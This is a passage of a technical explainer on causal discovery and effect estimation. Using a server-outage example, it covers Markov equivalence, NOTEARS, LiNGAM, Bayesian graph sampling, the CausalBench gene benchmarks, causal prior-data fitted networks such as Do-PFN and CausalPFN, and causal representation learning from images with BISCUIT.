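Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined to each other. Equivalent graphs can imply very different effects for the same action. Under the first graph, cooling a hot room lowers its outage risk from 38% to 18%, but under the other two it does not change the risk.

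The graph of severity, restarts and outages has a line between every pair of variables. The arrows can point in six ways without forming a loop, and all six resulting graphs are equivalent, so PC can't orient any of the lines. If the log omits severity, PC still joins restarts to outages, and its output doesn't show that a hidden cause is responsible for part of the association. Kori and Russo list the assumptions behind discovery up to equivalence: no missing common causes, the Markov assumption (given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect), and faithfulness.

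### When effects cancel out

Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose the log includes severity, but the engineers restart 5/7 of the servers with severe faults and 2/7 of those with mild ones. Restarted servers and the others then both go down 31.4% of the time, because the restarted servers' worse faults exactly cancel the benefit of restarting.

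PC would remove the line between restarts and outages, then turn the two remaining lines into arrows pointing to severity. In the resulting graph, restarts and outages cause severe faults, and restarts have no effect on outages.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) write in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that faithfulness is untestable, although exact cancellation is improbable if the strengths of the effects are independent random draws. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows never form a loop.) Near-cancellation is a more practical worry. With the original restart rates of 80% and 20%, the gap between 34% and 28% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points in a log of 1,000 faults. An ordinary test at the 5% level would fail to detect the gap in nearly half of such logs, and PC would then produce the same absurd graph.

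### Scoring whole graphs

Score-based methods rate each graph by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for extra arrows. There are 25 acyclic graphs on three variables and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten, so checking every graph is impractical beyond a few dozen variables at best. Greedy equivalence search instead adds and removes arrows until no single change improves the score.

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced this search with a smooth optimisation problem. Their method, NOTEARS, describes a graph on d variables by a d × d matrix W, whose entry w_ij is the strength of variable i's direct effect on variable j. With the data in a matrix X of n rows, it minimises

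F(W) = (1/2n) × ‖X − XW‖² + λ × ‖W‖₁

subject to h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0.

The first term of F is the squared error of predicting each variable from its direct causes. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the arrows' absolute strengths, and it keeps the number of arrows down.

NOTEARS rules out loops by requiring h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d to be zero, where W holds the strengths of the effects among d variables. W∘W squares every entry of W so that positive and negative loops cannot cancel. The diagonal of the k-th power of W∘W adds up the weighted routes that return to their starting point in k steps, and the exponential adds these up over every k, dividing by k!. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal, which is exactly d in a graph without loops. If two variables affect each other with strengths a and b, then h = 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only when a or b is zero. Because h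 changes smoothly, a standard optimiser can start with weak loops and penalise them increasingly until they are negligible. NOTEARS then deletes the small entries of W. The method takes about 50 lines of Python.

On simulated data with up to 100 variables, NOTEARS recovered dense graphs much better than a fast greedy search. Zheng and colleagues also tried both methods on measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in 7,466 human immune cells, for which biologists have an accepted network of 20 arrows. Each method's graph needed 22 corrections (added, deleted or reversed arrows) to match that network, two more than a graph with no arrows would need.

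### The variance artefact

The simulations had made the task easier than it looked. Variance tends to increase along the arrows of a simulated graph, so sorting the variables by variance roughly recovers their causal order. For example, if A causes B through the equation B = 1.5A + noise, and A and the noise each have a variance of 1, then B has a variance of 1.5² + 1 = 3.25.

Least squares makes use of this. For the graph A → B, the total squared error is the variance of A plus the variance left in B after predicting it from A, or 1 + 1 = 2. For B → A, it is 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56, so the correct direction has the lower error. But recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance to 100. The errors become 101 for A → B and 34 for B → A, so the wrong direction now has the lower error.

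Reisach and colleagues measured the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. In their standard simulations, this share averaged above 0.94. They then wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. This method matched NOTEARS on the raw data. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse. In the immune-cell data, the share of paths leading from lower to higher variance was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

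Rescaling doesn't fully fix the benchmarks, because the correlations between neighbouring variables also tend to grow along a simulated chain. A method can still use that pattern to guess the causal direction.

### Direction from the shape of the noise

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can determine the direction of an arrow between two variables when independence tests can't. It relies on an asymmetry between regressing the effect on the cause and regressing the cause on the effect.

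Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N, where N is independent of X and has the same distribution. When we predict Y from X, the residual is N, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, with residual (X − N)/2. This residual is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, because X and N are then equal, and it is −1 or 1 when Y is 0. The residual is uncorrelated with Y, but its size depends on Y, which shows that Y → X is the wrong direction.

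If X and N both followed a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the residual would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the asymmetry would disappear. LiNGAM therefore requires non-Gaussian noise, along with linear effects and no hidden common causes. Later results cover many non-linear relationships with additive noise, but they also assume something about the form of the equations.

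### Interventions, time order and several environments

Experiments can orient arrows without such assumptions about the noise. According to a theorem in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, the graph is uniquely determined if, for every arrow, some intervention sets exactly one of its two ends. In the disk example, one experiment is enough because disk errors are an end of both arrows. The company could replace the disks in a random half of the servers. If only outages change, the graph is heat → errors → outages. If only heat changes, both arrows are reversed. If both change, disk errors cause both.

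Time order is easier to obtain and can also rule out graphs. If rooms got hot before the errors appeared, and the errors appeared before the outages, only the first graph fits. But time order doesn't reveal a hidden common cause. Restarts come before outages, but if the log omits severity, which affects both, the estimated effect of restarts on outages would still be wrong.

Data from several environments help identify the direction of an arrow when a cause varies between them but the mechanism producing its effect doesn't. Suppose half the rooms are hot in one data centre and a tenth are hot in another. At both sites, 70% of the servers in hot rooms have disk errors. But among servers with disk errors, the share in hot rooms falls from 78% at the first site to 28% at the second. An arrow from heat to errors requires only the share of hot rooms to change between sites, whereas the opposite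 arrow requires both the frequency of errors and the rule producing heat to change. The comparison is less informative if the second site also has older disks, because the rule relating heat and errors may then change whichever way the arrow points.

Pooling data from different environments can hide differences in their causal structure. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* gives the example of a door that opens when pushed only if it is unlocked. A single graph learned from locked and unlocked doors together would include an arrow from pushing to opening, which is wrong for the locked doors.

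### Probabilities over many graphs

Software that returns one best graph has to choose somehow among graphs that fit equally well. If it happened to return heat ← errors → outages, the company would conclude that cooling is useless. A Bayesian method instead gives each graph G a posterior probability given the data D:

P(G given D) is proportional to P(D given G) × P(G)

If the three chains have equal prior probabilities P(G) and the score treats equivalent graphs alike, each chain gets the same posterior probability. The company then knows there is a one-in-three chance that cooling hot rooms prevents 20 outages per hundred servers and a two-in-three chance that it prevents none, so it has good reason to run a trial.

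There are too many possible graphs to list the probability of each one. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to draw graphs at random, approximately in proportion to their probabilities. Their system, DAG-GFlowNet, starts with a graph that has no arrows. At each step, the network assigns a probability to each arrow it could add and to stopping. The system excludes any arrow that would close a loop.

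The aim is for the probability of ending at G to be proportional to the score R(G) = P(D given G) × P(G). Training therefore pushes the network towards a balance for every graph G and every G′ that has one more arrow:

R(G′) × B(G given G′) × P(stop given G) = R(G) × P(G′ given G) × P(stop given G′)

Here B is a fixed probability of stepping back from G′ to G, such as one divided by the number of arrows in G′. The balance includes B because the network can reach the same graph by adding its arrows in different orders. Suppose there are two variables, the empty graph has a score of 1, and each of the two possible one-arrow graphs has a score of 2. The balance holds if the network stops immediately with probability 1/5 and adds each arrow with probability 2/5.

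A follow-up, *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), samples the parameters of the mechanisms along with the graph, since calculating an effect requires both. The posterior also shows where an experiment would be most informative. The agent in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* gets a reward for intervening in states where its arrow probabilities are most uncertain.

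However, a posterior assigns probability only to the graphs the method considers. If the log omits severity and the method allows no hidden causes, the method will divide all the probability among restart → outage, outage → restart and no arrow. None of these is the true explanation, and a longer log won't fix the problem.

### Tests on real gene perturbations

Outside simulations, researchers seldom know the true graph. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests discovery methods on data from experiments in which biologists reduced the activity of one gene at a time and measured the activity of the others in single cells. One dataset has 162,751 leukaemia cells and 622 perturbed genes, and the other has 162,733 retinal cells and 383 perturbed genes. About 11,000 cells in each dataset had no gene perturbed. A discovery method receives 80% of the cells and returns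 a list of arrows between genes, which is then checked against the remaining 20%.

The benchmark has two main scores. The mean Wasserstein distance measures how far the distribution of gene B's activity shifts when gene A is turned down, averaged over all predicted arrows from A to B, so higher is better. The false omission rate is the fraction of pairs with no predicted path from A to B in which turning down A did change B's activity, so lower is better.

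Methods that used the perturbations did no better than methods that used only undisturbed cells, contrary to theory and to results on simulated data. For example, GIES, the version of greedy search for interventional data, didn't beat the original. Most methods also couldn't handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues had to run them on small groups of genes and merge the results. Splitting the genes this way introduces hidden common causes.

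A public contest in 2023 changed the ranking. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *The CausalBench challenge*, report these scores for the leukaemia cells:

| Method | Mean shift, all perturbations | False omission rate, all perturbations | Mean shift, 25% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference (top 1,000 pairs) | 0.590 | 0.170 | 0.401 |
| Guanlab (top 1,000 pairs) | 0.495 | 0.170 | 0.354 |
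| BetterBoost | 0.447 | 0.165 | 0.345 |
| SparseRC | 0.357 | 0.165 | 0.291 |
| DCDI-G (earlier, neural network) | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.175 |
| GIES (earlier, greedy search) | 0.155 | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| GRNBoost (earlier, purely predictive) | 0.133 | 0.126 | – |

Mean Difference hardly counts as causal discovery. For each pair of genes A and B, it takes B's average activity when A is turned down, subtracts B's average in undisturbed cells, and keeps the pairs with the largest differences. This is how one would analyse an experiment, and the benchmark then rewards pairs that show large shifts in other cells from the same experiment. The method cannot estimate the effects of a gene that nobody has perturbed, and the scores do not distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through other genes.

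SparseRC's results are more encouraging for graph learning. It uses the NOTEARS constraint and assumes that a few root causes drive most of the activity in each cell. With a quarter of the perturbations, it had the lowest false omission rate of the methods compared, 0.164. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) instead used a predictive model to simulate unmeasured perturbations. Running the contest's best methods on the enlarged data lowered the false omission rate.

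Newer graph-learning methods are much faster, but their graphs still score far below the contest entries. *PACER* (Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues, 2026) learns an ordering of the variables and a probability for each arrow, which rules out loops, so it needs no penalty to prevent them. Its best version scored 0.183 on the leukaemia cells, the same as DCDI-G, but took under a minute instead of almost six hours. The comparison leaves out the contest winners, whose scores were two to three times as high.

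*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) reports the same gap between simulated and real cells. In noise-free simulations of 10 genes, with every gene perturbed, the two best methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that favours precision. On real melanoma cells, performance was unreliable.

### Pretrained models and language models

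Several recent systems learn to do causal discovery from examples. Their developers train a neural network on a huge number of simulated datasets with known graphs, and the network then predicts the graph for a new dataset directly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods, old and new, on 1,200 structural causal models. Of these, 1,000 were random, 100 described processes such as housing or IT operations, and 100 used scientific formulas. The table gives the average F1 score for arrows, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, from 1,000 rows of observational data per test:

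| Method | Random models | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

By this measure, NOTEARS did no better than putting the variables in a random order, although it needed only about half as many corrections on the random models. More data helped little beyond a point. On models with 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.64 with 1,000 rows to 0.66 with 10,000.

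The pretrained systems may lead partly because their training data resembles the test data. On 13 real datasets with published graphs, FoundCause fell to 0.21, and another pretrained system, CDFM, came first with 0.39. Those graphs come from experts or experiments and may contain errors, but scores on simulated data still give a user with a new dataset little basis for picking a method.

Prior knowledge can narrow the choice of graphs. Viñas Torné and colleagues let only transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, have outgoing arrows. This raised the fastest version's score on the leukaemia cells from 0.153 to 0.183, though its false omission rate got slightly worse.

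Language models are a newer source of such knowledge, since they can infer from the variables' names that heat is more likely to cause disk errors than the reverse. Li and colleagues mention CausalGraphBench, which compares language models' graphs with curated ones, and PromptBN, which builds graphs with little or no data. They caution that this work tests something different from discovery in numerical data, because the answer can come from the meaning of the names. A well-known graph may also have appeared in the model's training data.

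In Bayesian terms, a language model's prediction about the causal graph G belongs in the prior, P(G). Equivalent graphs have the same P(D given G), so observational data don't change their relative probabilities. If the model assigns 90% to heat → errors → outages and 5% to each of the other two equivalent graphs, those relative odds stay the same even after a million rows of observational data. Correcting a wrong prediction about direction would therefore take an experiment or an added assumption that distinguishes the graphs.

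## How are neural networks trained to estimate effects directly?

A company that only wants to know the effect of restarts may not need a causal graph. Since 2025, several teams have trained neural networks that take a table of records as input and return the estimated effect of an action. Statistical estimators that have been in use for decades still outperform these networks on some tests.

### Regression, weighting and a combination of the two

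Suppose the company's log records severity, and severity is the only common cause of restarts and outages. Regression adjustment applies the back-door formula with a fitted model, m, which uses a fault's severity to predict the risk of an outage after a restart. Its predictions average 0.25 over all 1,000 faults, as before.

Inverse propensity weighting models the engineers' decisions instead of the outages. The propensity, π, is the probability of a restart given the recorded variables, which is 0.8 for severe faults and 0.2 for mild ones. Engineers restart only one in five servers with mild faults, so each of those restarts has to stand for five faults, while a restart after a severe fault stands for 1.25. The 160 outages among restarted servers with severe faults then count as 200, and the 10 among those with mild faults count as 50. As shares of all faults:

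0.16/0.8 + 0.01/0.2 = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25

This estimate is also unreliable when an action is rare. If engineers restarted 1% of the servers with mild faults, each restarted server would represent 100 servers with mild faults.

The first method needs a correct model of the outcome and the second a correct model of the action. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a combination, championed by the statistician James Robins, that needs only one of the two to be correct. Let T be 1 for a restarted server and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 for an outage and 0 otherwise. The doubly robust estimate of P(outage given do(restart)) is the average, over all faults, of

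m + (T/π) × (Y − m)

The first term is the regression prediction. The second takes the prediction's errors on the servers that engineers restarted and weights them to represent all faults.

Suppose m is wrong because it ignores severity and predicts 0.34 for every fault. Among the 400 restarted servers with severe faults, m predicts 136 outages but there were 160, an excess of 24, which becomes 30 after division by 0.8. Among the 100 with mild faults, m predicts 34 outages but there were 10, a shortfall of 24, which becomes 120 after division by 0.2. The correction is therefore (30 − 120)/1,000 = −0.09, and the estimate is 0.34 − 0.09 = 0.25. Now suppose m is right but π is wrong, say 0.5 for every fault. The errors of m average zero at each severity, so the correction is zero even with the wrong weights, and the estimate is still 0.25.

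In a large sample, the remaining bias is the average of

(true risk − m) × (true propensity/π − 1)

This product is zero if either factor is zero and small if both are small, which is useful because machine learning models are usually a little wrong. But if both models ignore severity, the estimate is 0.34, the raw rate in the log. The same happens if the log doesn't record severity, so double robustness doesn't protect against a hidden confounder.

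### Training on synthetic causal models

With these methods, an analyst has to choose an estimator and fit it again for every dataset. A prior-data fitted network does most of the work in advance. The idea was first used for ordinary prediction, notably in a network called TabPFN. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe the causal version:

1. Draw a random structural causal model from a prior, a distribution over models that the developers have chosen.
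2. Run its equations to generate a table of observational data.
3. Set the action from outside, run the equations for a new case, and note the outcome.
4. Show the network the table, the new case and the action, and adjust its weights so that it gives the outcome from step 3 a higher probability.

After many such rounds, the developers freeze the weights. A user then supplies a real dataset as context, much as one prompts a language model, and the network estimates the effect without further training. The training data must be mostly synthetic because step 3 requires the outcomes of actions that nobody took.

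Many causal models could have generated the same table, and the network sees only the table. It does best in training by averaging over those models according to how probable the table makes each one:

P(y given do(a), x, data) = Σ_M P(y given do(a), x, M) × P(M given data)

Here x is the data recorded about the new case, and M ranges over the causal models in the prior. This is a posterior average like the one over graphs, but the network learns to output the result without listing the models.

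### Do-PFN and CausalPFN

The first two such networks appeared in June 2025 and were trained under opposite assumptions about confounding. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) included hidden confounders in the prior. Its random graphs have up to ten variables, and each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, passed through one of three simple functions, plus noise. The tables have between 10 and 2,200 rows, and the action has two possible values. The network is small, with 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card.

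The team tested Do-PFN on six causal structures, with 100 synthetic datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN, a network trained on the same synthetic models to predict outcomes without interventions. It also estimated effects about as well as a method that was given the true causal graph. Do-PFN's predicted outcomes were consistently a little too high, but by about the same amount under both actions, so the errors largely cancelled out in the difference between them.

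Robertson and colleagues also used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school admissions. Nobody had run the interventions, so they simulated the "true" outcomes from a model fitted to a widely accepted graph. A good score on these datasets shows agreement with that fitted model, and they acknowledge that their validation is mainly synthetic.

Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, instead assume that the data include every common cause. To build a training example, they start with a table, either synthetic or one of 337 real ones. They choose some columns as the recorded variables and relabel two others as the expected outcomes with and without the action. A random function of the recorded variables sets the probability of the action, strictly between 0 and 1. The network then receives the outcome only for the action that was drawn. There is no hidden confounding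 because the action depends only on the recorded variables and chance.

CausalPFN outputs a histogram with 1,024 bins, showing how probable each value of the expected outcome is. Its developers compared it with a dozen established estimators on 310 semi-synthetic tasks, which combine real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes. It had the best average rank for individual effects, 2.30. The runner-up, at 3.57, was the T-Learner, which fits one outcome model to cases with the action and another to cases without it, then subtracts one prediction from the other. For average effects, CausalPFN came third at 4.45, just behind the T-Learner at 4.31 and propensity weighting at 4.41. It did worse on tables with around a million rows than on samples of 50,000.

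*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents a third network, CausalFM, which has separate versions for back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and instrumental variables. Users decide which version applies based on their knowledge of the subject.

Stith and colleagues ran all three on simulated versions of a well-known job training dataset, where people who took the training differ greatly from those who didn't. Cresswell also worked on CausalPFN, so this wasn't a fully independent test. The simulated outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics, which suits CausalPFN's assumption. The two comparison groups, CPS and PSID, come from two American surveys, and each error in the average effect is a fraction of the true effect:

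| Method | Error in individual effects, CPS (thousands) | Error in individual effects, PSID (thousands) | Error in average effect, CPS | Error in average effect, PSID | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 115 |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 |
| T-Learner | 9.04 | 13.65 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1,803 |
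| Doubly robust learner | 13.45 | 24.09 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 1,821 |
| Propensity weighting | – | – | 0.15 | 0.08 | – |

CausalPFN roughly matched a carefully tuned T-Learner in a hundredth of the time. Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank the estimated effect almost to zero. The hidden confounders in Do-PFN's prior may not explain its result, because the version of CausalFM in this test assumes there are none and shrank the effect even more. The doubly robust learner also performed poorly. Its guarantee requires at least one good model and enough data.

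It isn't clear that a network needs causal pretraining to estimate effects well. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) includes a test with all common causes recorded, in which CausalPFN had an error of 0.208. A recent TabPFN, trained only for prediction but used inside a doubly robust learner, had an error of 0.143. In a front-door setting, the error was 0.368 for Do-PFN and 0.485 for CausalPFN, but 0.227 for ordinary neural networks combined with the front-door formula. In these tests, using the right formula helped more than causal pretraining.

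### Networks from 2026

Several later networks handle problems that the first ones couldn't. *Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments* (2026) introduces CCPFN, which estimates how the outcome varies with the level of a continuous action, such as how long to wait before a restart. Stith and colleagues also describe CausalLongPFN, which predicts the outcome of a planned sequence of actions from a case's history, and TabPFN-CFM, which predicts both the graph and the effects and can take a known graph as input. A network by Reuter and colleagues accepts partial knowledge, such as that severity comes before restarts in the causal order, which considerably improves its estimates. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) trains a network jointly on the outcomes of the action taken and the action not taken.

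### Does the answer just reflect the prior?

If the data don't determine the effect, the estimate depends on the prior. Suppose the prior contains only two of the causal models that fit the log without severity equally well. In the original model, restarts prevent 15 outages per hundred faults, and in the other they cause 6. If the prior gives 90% to the second model, the best estimate is 3.9 additional outages per hundred faults (0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 15). If it gives 90% to the first, the best estimate is 12.9 outages prevented. A longer log wouldn't change either estimate, because both models would still fit it equally well.

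Robertson and colleagues want Do-PFN to express uncertainty when the data don't determine an effect, and they report that it does. In the test with a hidden confounder, its predictions were widely spread, and its intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should. When the data did determine the effect, the intervals were slightly too wide. They also argue that data can contain causal traces that narrow down the effect even when the standard formulas fail.

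Both replies depend on the prior. The traces exist because the synthetic mechanisms add noise to a simple function of the causes, which real mechanisms may not do. The test datasets used the same family of functions as the training data, so a network that had learned its prior well should pass. In the two-model example, a network that assigns 90% probability to "harmful" would be well calibrated across logs drawn from that prior but still wrong about this company.

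Do-PFN predicts the outcome itself, so for a yes-or-no outcome such as an outage, it outputs a single probability. If the two models were equally likely, with one putting the risk after do(restart) at 25% and the other at 34%, Do-PFN would output 29.5%. This number doesn't show whether the risk is known to be 29.5% or the two models disagree. A histogram over the risk, like CausalPFN's, could show a peak for each model. But CausalPFN's prior excludes hidden confounders, so a well-trained CausalPFN would settle on 34% and become more certain as the log grew.

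Balazadeh and colleagues defend the restriction with a theorem. As the dataset grows, the average of the ideal posterior converges to the true expected outcome if and only if the prior contains only models in which the observational data determine that outcome. The prior must also cover the true process. Ma and colleagues object to Do-PFN on the same grounds, because its posterior "may never concentrate around the true causal quantity". On this view, the network is useful only after the user has established that the effect is identifiable, which is the hardest part of the problem.

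Even when the effect is identifiable, the prior can distort the estimate. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh et al., 2026) measures the confounding in synthetic datasets from the priors of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM. The measure is the true average effect minus the raw difference between the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. In the restart log, the true effect is −0.15, the raw difference is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the measure is about −0.45. In the synthetic datasets, the values cluster tightly around zero. Training on such data gives a network a prior that favors estimates close to the raw difference, and it may take a very large dataset to overcome this. IHDP, a standard benchmark on which CausalPFN did well, has a value of only about −0.02, so good scores there are weak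 evidence that a network will do well on heavily confounded data.

The proposed remedy draws many possible outcome models and propensities from the posterior and applies the doubly robust correction to each draw. On 77 benchmark datasets, this clearly helped TabPFN, whose corrected versions came closest to the classical doubly robust estimator's distribution in 71% of runs. The results for CausalPFN were mixed. At one setting, the uncorrected version came closest in 54% of runs, but a corrected version had the best-calibrated intervals on 45% of the datasets, compared with 31% for the uncorrected one. The correction also became less reliable with more than about 5,000 training rows, because TabPFN estimated propensities near 0 and 1 poorly.

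A network's separate estimates for individual units don't determine how uncertain the average effect is. Suppose a network is uncertain by 10 percentage points about the effect on each of 1,000 servers. If the errors are independent, the average effect is uncertain by only about 0.3 points, but if they are all shared, it is uncertain by the full 10. *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models* (2026) reports that intervals for the average built from separate estimates contain the true value less often than they should.

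Balazadeh and colleagues tested CausalPFN on processes outside its prior by training versions of it on data from one family of functions, such as sine waves, and testing them on another, such as polynomials. The intervals became severely overconfident. The team removed the overconfidence in their tests by widening the intervals until they contained enough of the outcomes in the observational data. This method can't detect a hidden confounder because it checks only the outcomes of actions people actually chose. For example, predictions of 34% and 28% would pass this check on a log that doesn't record severity.

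Some of the 2026 networks therefore return a range of effects. One, from *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026), gives bounds on the effect for an assumed strength of hidden confounding. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) uses a prior that covers every structural causal model whose observed variables are discrete. With enough data, its posterior spans exactly the effects that are consistent with the data. For the log without severity, this range runs from 47 outages prevented per hundred faults to 53 caused. The prior still determines which values within the range get the most probability, but it no longer determines the endpoints.

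## Where do the causal variables come from when the data are images or video?

The methods so far all start from a table like the restart log, with one column for the action and another for the outcome. A robot's camera supplies pixels instead. A colour image of 640 × 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and the robot can't set any of them directly. It acts on objects, for example by pushing a block or opening a drawer. To predict what would happen under do(red block 10 cm to the left), a method must first extract variables such as the block's position from the image.

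Causal representation learning is the task of identifying high-level causal variables, and the relations between them, from low-level observations such as pixels. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues described this task in their 2021 paper *Towards Causal Representation Learning*.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose a red block and a blue block slide along separate tracks on a table. Let C1 and C2 be their distances from the centre. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The same scene can also be described by two other numbers:

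A = (C1 + C2)/√2

B = (C2 − C1)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Like C1 and C2, A and B are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. A decoder (the part of a model that draws the image) can place the red block at (A − B)/√2 and the blue one at (A + B)/√2. It then produces the same images, with the same frequencies, as a decoder that uses C1 and C2. The two descriptions therefore can't be told apart from any number of images, and the same is true for a rotation by any other angle.

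The difference between the two descriptions matters when an agent acts. Pushing the red block by 1 unit changes only C1 in one description, but in the other it raises A by 0.71 and lowers B by 0.71. A planner that treated A as a variable it could set without changing B would be planning to move both blocks at once.

LiNGAM could use non-Gaussian noise to distinguish cause from effect only because its equations were linear. Image decoders are non-linear, so a model can transform each variable to follow a Gaussian distribution, rotate the transformed variables, and use a decoder that reverses both steps. The images alone therefore don't determine the original variables. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) traces this general result to papers by Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999 and Locatello and colleagues in 2019.

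### What pins the variables down

Actions help because most of them affect only a few things. In the block example, a push on the red block changes one number in the first description and two in the second. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues proved that pairs of images from before and after random interventions can identify the variables under mild assumptions, even if nobody records what each intervention changed.

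Other methods need different extra information. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) reviews several that use sequences of images. One requires a record of which variable each action targeted. Another requires that no two variables have the same set of causes. A third needs at least 2K + 1 different settings of some outside condition, such as the action, to identify K variables.

BISCUIT assumes that an action affects each variable through an on/off switch, which selects one mechanism when the agent interacts with the variable and another when it doesn't. The training data include the images and some record of the action, such as the position of a robot arm, but not the switches.

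For the blocks, suppose that touching a block raises its expected position by 1 unit:

| What the arm touches | Mean of C1 | Mean of C2 | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red block | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Blue block | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

One switch per variable is enough for C1 and C2, which have two possible means each, but not for A and B, which have three each.

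This argument fails if the arm always touches both blocks together. Then only the first and last rows occur, so A needs one switch, B needs none, and the rotated description fits perfectly. The theorem behind BISCUIT therefore requires that no variable's switch can be worked out from another's. It also requires that interactions either change the shape of each variable's distribution, such as its spread, or have effects that depend on the previous state in a different way for each variable. Shifting every variable by a fixed amount is not enough. Finally, every image must reveal the values of all the variables, and there must be no hidden common causes.

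If the switches don't depend on the previous state, as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 different actions can be enough for K variables. For 18 variables that is 6 actions, compared with 37 under the 2K + 1 rule.

The version of BISCUIT for complex scenes works as follows:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, turns each frame into a short list of numbers. The causal variables are still mixed together in this list.
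2. A second, invertible network remixes the list into a new one, z, which has more entries than the expected number of variables.
3. For each entry of z, a small network takes the action and the previous z and outputs a switch value. Training gradually forces this value towards one of two extremes.
4. Another small network takes the previous z and the switch, and predicts the mean and spread of that entry in the next frame.
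5. Training adjusts the networks in steps 2 to 4 together to make the next frames in the data as probable as possible. Ideally, each causal variable ends up in its own entry and the spare entries carry no information.

### What remains undetermined

Even with perfect training, BISCUIT recovers the variables only up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each one. The red block's position might be the seventh entry of z, measured on a stretched or reversed scale. Kori and Russo list what can remain open for each part of a causal world model:

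| Part of the model | What can remain open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All the variables together | A linear remix and a shift, or under stronger assumptions only order, scale and zero point | Rotated axes, or centimetres instead of inches |
| List of objects | Order | The red block may be object 1 or object 2 |
| Attributes of one object | A linear remix within that object | Two coordinates of the block mixed together |
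| Causal graph | The direction of some arrows | Any Markov equivalent graph |
| Effect of an action on the state | Relabelling that matches the relabelled states and actions | "Push object 1" becomes "push object 2" |

The weaker guarantee in the first row still allows the 45-degree rotation, so a method with only that guarantee has not solved the block problem. BISCUIT's guarantee rules out the rotation, but it constrains the scale of each variable less than the stronger guarantee in that row does.

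Kori and Russo show that relabelling the variables doesn't change an agent's best plans, as long as the actions and goals are relabelled consistently with the states. But a person who wants to forbid tilting a tray by more than 20 degrees has to know which variable is the tilt and which of its values corresponds to 20 degrees, and finding that out takes some labelled examples.

### Results in simulation and on a real camera

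Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT on simulated scenes, including a three-fingered robot that handles a cube and a kitchen with 18 causal variables. They matched each true variable to one entry of z and calculated R², the share of the variable's variation that the entry explains. R² averaged 0.97 for the robot and 0.96 for the kitchen, while three earlier methods reached at most 0.32 and 0.63. The main failure in the kitchen was that the egg and the plate stayed partly mixed, probably because the agent can hold only one of them at a time and they can't occupy the same place.

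They also swapped entries of z between two kitchen images to turn on a stove while leaving the egg raw. The decoder drew the result correctly, although this combination never occurs in the simulator, where the egg cooks as soon as the stove comes on.

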